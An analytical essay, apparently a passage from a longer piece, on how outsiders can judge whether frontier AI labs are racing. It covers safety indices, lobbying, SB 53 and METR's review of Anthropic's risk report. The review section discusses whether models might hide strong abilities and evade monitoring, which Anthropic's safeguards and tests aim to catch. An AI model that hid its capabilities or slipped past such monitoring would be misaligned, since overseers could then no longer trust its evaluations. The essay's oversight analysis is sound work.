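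Critics who care about speed list different indicators. In October the AI policy advocate Nathan Calvin published nine complaints about Anthropic, which Mowshowitz reproduces. They include the company's in-house chip team, $500 billion in compute deals and heavy internal spending on accelerating AI research, none of which the index scores. Amodei replied that these were ordinary business. He has a point, since any frontier lab needs compute, whether cautious or racing. Another item on Calvin's list is more informative. After several companies signed a White House accord on superintelligence, Anthropic commented that "you can't do safety from second place", whereas its 2023 argument for building frontier models required only that it stay near the front. Amodei agreed that the company could have handled this better.

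### Rhetoric and lobbying

One of the index's main findings is that "safety rhetoric outpaces revealed behavior". It names Google DeepMind, OpenAI and xAI, whose leaders' reassuring public statements differ from what the companies do commercially and politically. Reviewers noted that OpenAI opposed California's AI safety law, SB 53, changed its position on an Illinois bill within a month, and has a connection to Leading the Future, a political fundraising group. They also contrasted the public messages of Google DeepMind's chief executive, Demis Hassabis, with Google's record, which they called "largely uncooperative on policy".

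Lobbying records are some of the index's best evidence on racing, because lobbying is hard to fake. A company that asks for regulation in essays but opposes it in state legislatures is probably unwilling to accept the delay regulation would bring, unless it objects only to a particular bill.

The finding doesn't name Anthropic, and the reviewers considered its policy engagement generally positive. But they considered only evidence from up to June 3. Calvin's list includes a draft federal bill that Anthropic shared with Congress and that later leaked. The bill would have overridden significant parts of state law, and Mowshowitz thought it was not clearly better than passing nothing. Amodei replied that Anthropic had supported SB 53 when this was politically risky, and had argued for a stronger version than the one that passed.

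### Objections and other ratings

The institute acknowledges that it can't verify what companies tell it and must assume their official reports are truthful. It also has trouble distinguishing a lab that tests carefully but publishes little from one that barely tests, so the index favours companies that publish a lot.

Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* raises another objection: the institute has long campaigned for aggressive action against catastrophic AI risk, and several of its reviewers share its concerns. Its chair, Max Tegmark, said in announcing the results that AI companies were "sprinting toward a cliff". Two of the 37 indicators reward companies for cooperating with the institute, one for answering its survey and the other for endorsing a 2025 statement it organised, which called for a ban on superintelligence until it is safe. But a pessimistic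 panel would probably mark every company down, which affects the level of the grades more than their order. The ranking is therefore more trustworthy than the finding that no company deserves better than a C+.

Mistral, which came last, told Axios that the index penalises open models, which customers can download and fit with their own safety controls. It argued that such models also prevent a handful of companies from deciding in private what is safe for everyone. The complaint is partly fair. For example, one indicator is whether a company stops customers from removing safeguards by fine-tuning, which is nearly impossible once they have the model. But Mistral also hasn't published a safety framework or answered the survey, and it could do both while releasing open models. OpenAI's tests of gpt-oss show that a company can study the worst uses of an open model before releasing it.

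The nonprofit SaferAI rates only companies' published safety frameworks. Its ratings are well suited to catching a lab that weakens a pause condition, but they can't show whether a lab follows its framework. Zach Stein-Perlman's AI Lab Watch covers more broadly what labs do to avert catastrophe, but he last updated it in September 2025, before most of the events that matter here.

These three ratings share some source material, so agreement among them is weaker evidence than three independent verdicts would be. The Future of Life Institute used SaferAI's indicators and evidence for its safety-framework domain, and AI Lab Watch's list of research for its existential-safety domain.

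### What the law makes labs publish

SB 53 has been in force since January 2026. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) quotes its central rule, that a large frontier developer must "write, implement, comply with" and publish a framework for handling catastrophic risks. A developer must also publish a report when it deploys a new frontier model. In it, the developer must summarise its assessments of catastrophic risk and their results, disclose how far outside evaluators were involved, and describe any other steps the framework required. New York's RAISE Act, due to take effect in January 2027, and Illinois's SB 315 contain much the same requirement. The Illinois law also requires independent audits.

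None of the three sets a minimum testing time. The report is due "before, or concurrently with" deployment, so a lab can publish it on launch day, too late for outsiders to object before release. A lab could comply by summarising a single afternoon of testing and stating that no outside evaluator took part.

The European Union's code of practice, which developers can sign to help show that they comply with the EU's AI Act, comes closest to setting a minimum time for outside evaluations, at 20 business days. METR (2026) had ten business days with Claude Opus 5.5 before the model's September release. That may have been enough for METR's focus, which was how much the model could speed up AI research, because METR already knew Anthropic's models well. But it described the evaluation as preliminary. The code also requires measurable risk levels, including at least one that the model hasn't reached,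 which makes vague thresholds harder to defend.

| Conduct | What the state laws make public | What remains voluntary |
|---|---|---|
| Release timing | Nothing beyond the launch itself | Planned dates and reasons for changing them |
| Testing before release | Summary of results, extent of outside involvement | Length of testing, version tested, testers' terms |
| Internal use | The lab's general approach to the risks | Date of first use, number of users, what they used it for |
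| Compute for safety | Nothing | Everything |
| Capability jumps | Nothing specific | Benchmark scores, comparisons with the trend |
| Models held back | Nothing, because the duty to report starts with deployment | Everything |
| Pause conditions | The framework, including any thresholds | Whether to promise a pause at all |

Labs also send California's emergency office regular summaries of their assessments of the risks from internal use, but the public does not receive them.

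Requiring labs to follow their own frameworks should make pause conditions more credible, but probably only slightly. A lab facing an expensive pause can keep its promise, break it openly or revise it beforehand. Under SB 53, breaking it can bring a fine of up to $1 million per violation, which is trivial next to a delay costing hundreds of millions. Revising it remains legal, as long as the lab publishes the change and its reasons within 30 days. The law may even encourage labs to make vague promises, since violations of those are hard to prove.

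A lab can also keep its stricter promises out of the document that binds it. Calvin criticises Anthropic for creating a "frontier compliance framework" alongside its Responsible Scaling Policy. He says the new document is weaker and has no binding provisions on internal deployment. Amodei defends the arrangement as necessary for flexibility. It is defensible, because a company that could be fined for breaking any promise beyond the legal minimum would make fewer of them. But outsiders then have to read both documents, the compliance framework for what Anthropic must do and the scaling policy for what it says it intends to do.

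### METR's review of Anthropic's risk report

The laws mostly produce summaries written by the labs, so someone still has to check the evidence behind them. In its August *Risk Report* (2026), which covers its models up to July, Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk from misaligned models from "very low" to "low", according to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). It also disclosed a previously missed eleven-month gap in its classifiers, which made its earlier assessment of chemical and biological risks look too favourable. A company gains little by volunteering such facts, so they make the rest of the report somewhat more believable.

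Anthropic argues that its models are unlikely to be hiding strong abilities, that its tests are unlikely to have missed severe misalignment, and that its safeguards would probably prevent a catastrophe if one of its models did misbehave. In October, three METR researchers examined this argument in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). They agreed that the risk was probably low, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, and they put less weight on Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version also led them to think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

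The verdict of low risk is weak evidence that Anthropic is cautious. If the risk was low because the models couldn't do enough damage, a racing lab with the same models would have received the same verdict. The verdict also goes out of date quickly. Time horizons double about every 3.6 months on METR's latest trend, so by early December a typical frontier model's horizon would be about two and a half times as long as in mid-July. The criticism of Anthropic's methods gives outsiders better evidence of its conduct, as does Anthropic's decision to let METR publish it.

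Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review by Jurkovic and colleagues but did neither. The reviewers state that they changed none of their conclusions during Anthropic's review of their text. However, they worked only from the internal version of the risk report and described their review as relatively lightweight.

Anthropic has since offered better terms. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a METR team would get access like an employee's, including company laptops, office space and internal tools. Anthropic gave up its veto over what the team publishes. It can still require redactions in a few categories agreed in advance, such as customer data and model architecture, but METR can say publicly whether it considers the redactions justified.

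Deeper access can make an assessment harder for outsiders to check. In October, METR saw little and Anthropic redacted nothing. For its November assessment of Anthropic's research speed, METR saw far more, but Anthropic's redactions kept it from publishing most of its best evidence. METR added a table of what it could and couldn't discuss. The November conclusion probably rests on better evidence than the October one, but outsiders have to take more of it on trust.

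Whether they should trust METR is also disputed. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that METR is too small and too close to the company. METR acknowledges that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and it works in a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges writes that an accountant with such ties would probably have to withdraw from an audit. Amodei compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors regulators place inside banks, but those supervisors have legal authority, while METR depends on access that Anthropic can revoke.

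The October review, published a month after Gyges wrote, shows that these ties didn't stop METR from reaching unwelcome conclusions, though they could still have softened its wording or influenced what it chose to examine. METR's lack of legal authority is the bigger weakness. But outsiders would notice if Anthropic expelled METR after a critical report, and could treat that as fairly strong evidence against the company.

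### Employees as witnesses

Employees can reveal things that a lab would never put in a risk report. Much of the best evidence of racing came from them, including that GPT-4o got nine days of safety testing and that OpenAI refused its Superalignment team's requests for compute. But the people who speak are not a random sample. Former employees may be resentful, and current ones often own shares and depend on the company for their careers. Testimony is more convincing when it goes against the speaker's interest, and more useful when it includes checkable details, such as how many days a team had for its tests, than when it describes a company's general attitude.

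Labs can also discourage people from speaking. The Future of Life Institute's reviewers found that several companies didn't follow their written policies when staff raised concerns. The reviewers cited Meta's enforcement of a non-disparagement agreement, complaints of retaliation at Google DeepMind and an alleged firing at OpenAI.

Outsiders would find it hard to interpret a dismissal. If a lab fires a safety researcher for mishandling confidential information, the researcher might say the real offence was speaking frankly to an outside evaluator. Both could be partly right if the researcher told the evaluator more than company policy allows, but the lab enforced the policy more strictly than usual because the information was embarrassing. Outsiders would need to know what the researcher shared, whether the evaluator's agreement with the lab covered it, and how the lab treats similar breaches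 in other departments. Without those facts, the dismissal would be weak evidence of racing, because a cautious lab also has to protect secrets that could help attackers or rivals.

The effect on future testimony may matter more. Suppose a lab skips an important test, and there is a 50% chance that an employee will say so publicly. Silence is then twice as likely if the lab did run the test, so it is modest evidence of good conduct. If fear of dismissal lowers the chance of someone speaking to 20%, the ratio falls to

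1 / (1 − 0.2) = 1.25

and silence means very little. This would hurt a cautious lab too, because its employees' failure to complain would no longer count for much in its favour.

Legal protection could reduce that fear, but it has gaps. SB 53 protects certain employees who report catastrophic dangers to the state attorney general, federal authorities or colleagues with the power to act. That list doesn't include private evaluators such as METR. In the Future of Life Institute's assessment, Anthropic and OpenAI were the only two of the nine companies that had published a whistleblowing policy, but both scored at or near zero on parts of the process for handling complaints, such as investigation standards.

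### Measures that labs learn to satisfy

Once a rating affects a lab's reputation, the lab has a reason to raise it with as little effort as possible. Tegmark told Axios that the Future of Life Institute's survey was already influencing discussions inside the companies. The index is meant to have that influence, but the influence also makes later grades harder to interpret, because a racing lab will make easy improvements as readily as a cautious one. The institute lists ways for each company to raise its score "with relatively modest effort", though some of them, such as restoring a pause commitment, would take much more.

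A rough calculation shows how this could work. Suppose reviewers give equal weight to every indicator in a domain, which they don't have to do. A company with an F on three of the ten information-sharing indicators could raise them to an A by publishing its system prompt (the standing instructions it gives a model), publishing a description of how its models should behave, and filing a report with the G7. Its overall score would rise by

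(3 × 4.0) / 10 / 6 = 0.2

If the same company also went from an A to an F on outside testing before release, one of six indicators in its domain, it would lose 4.0 / 6 / 6, or about 0.11. On these weights, a company could stop all outside testing, publish three documents and finish with a higher score. Reviewers would probably mark the company down more heavily than this, which is a good argument for letting experts use their judgement instead of a formula.

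A lab's disclosures are harder to game when someone else holds the records. An evaluator knows which days it had a model and which version it tested, so a lab couldn't inflate those figures without the evaluator's help. Cloud providers' bills limit what a lab can claim about its compute. Embedded evaluators could inspect access logs to find the date a model was first used internally. Benchmark scores are easier to inflate, since a lab can train for a known test. An evaluator can reduce this problem by writing new tests after the lab has finished training.

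Random checks would make the remaining figures more reliable. Suppose a lab reports ten figures and has padded two of them, and an auditor examines three chosen at random. If the auditor recognises padding on sight, the chance of catching at least one padded figure is

1 − (8/10 × 7/9 × 6/8) ≈ 0.53

A lab that kept this up through four such audits would have about a 5% chance of escaping detection. The auditor would need access to everything behind the ten figures but would need to publish very little of it, so the lab couldn't cite trade secrets as a reason to refuse.
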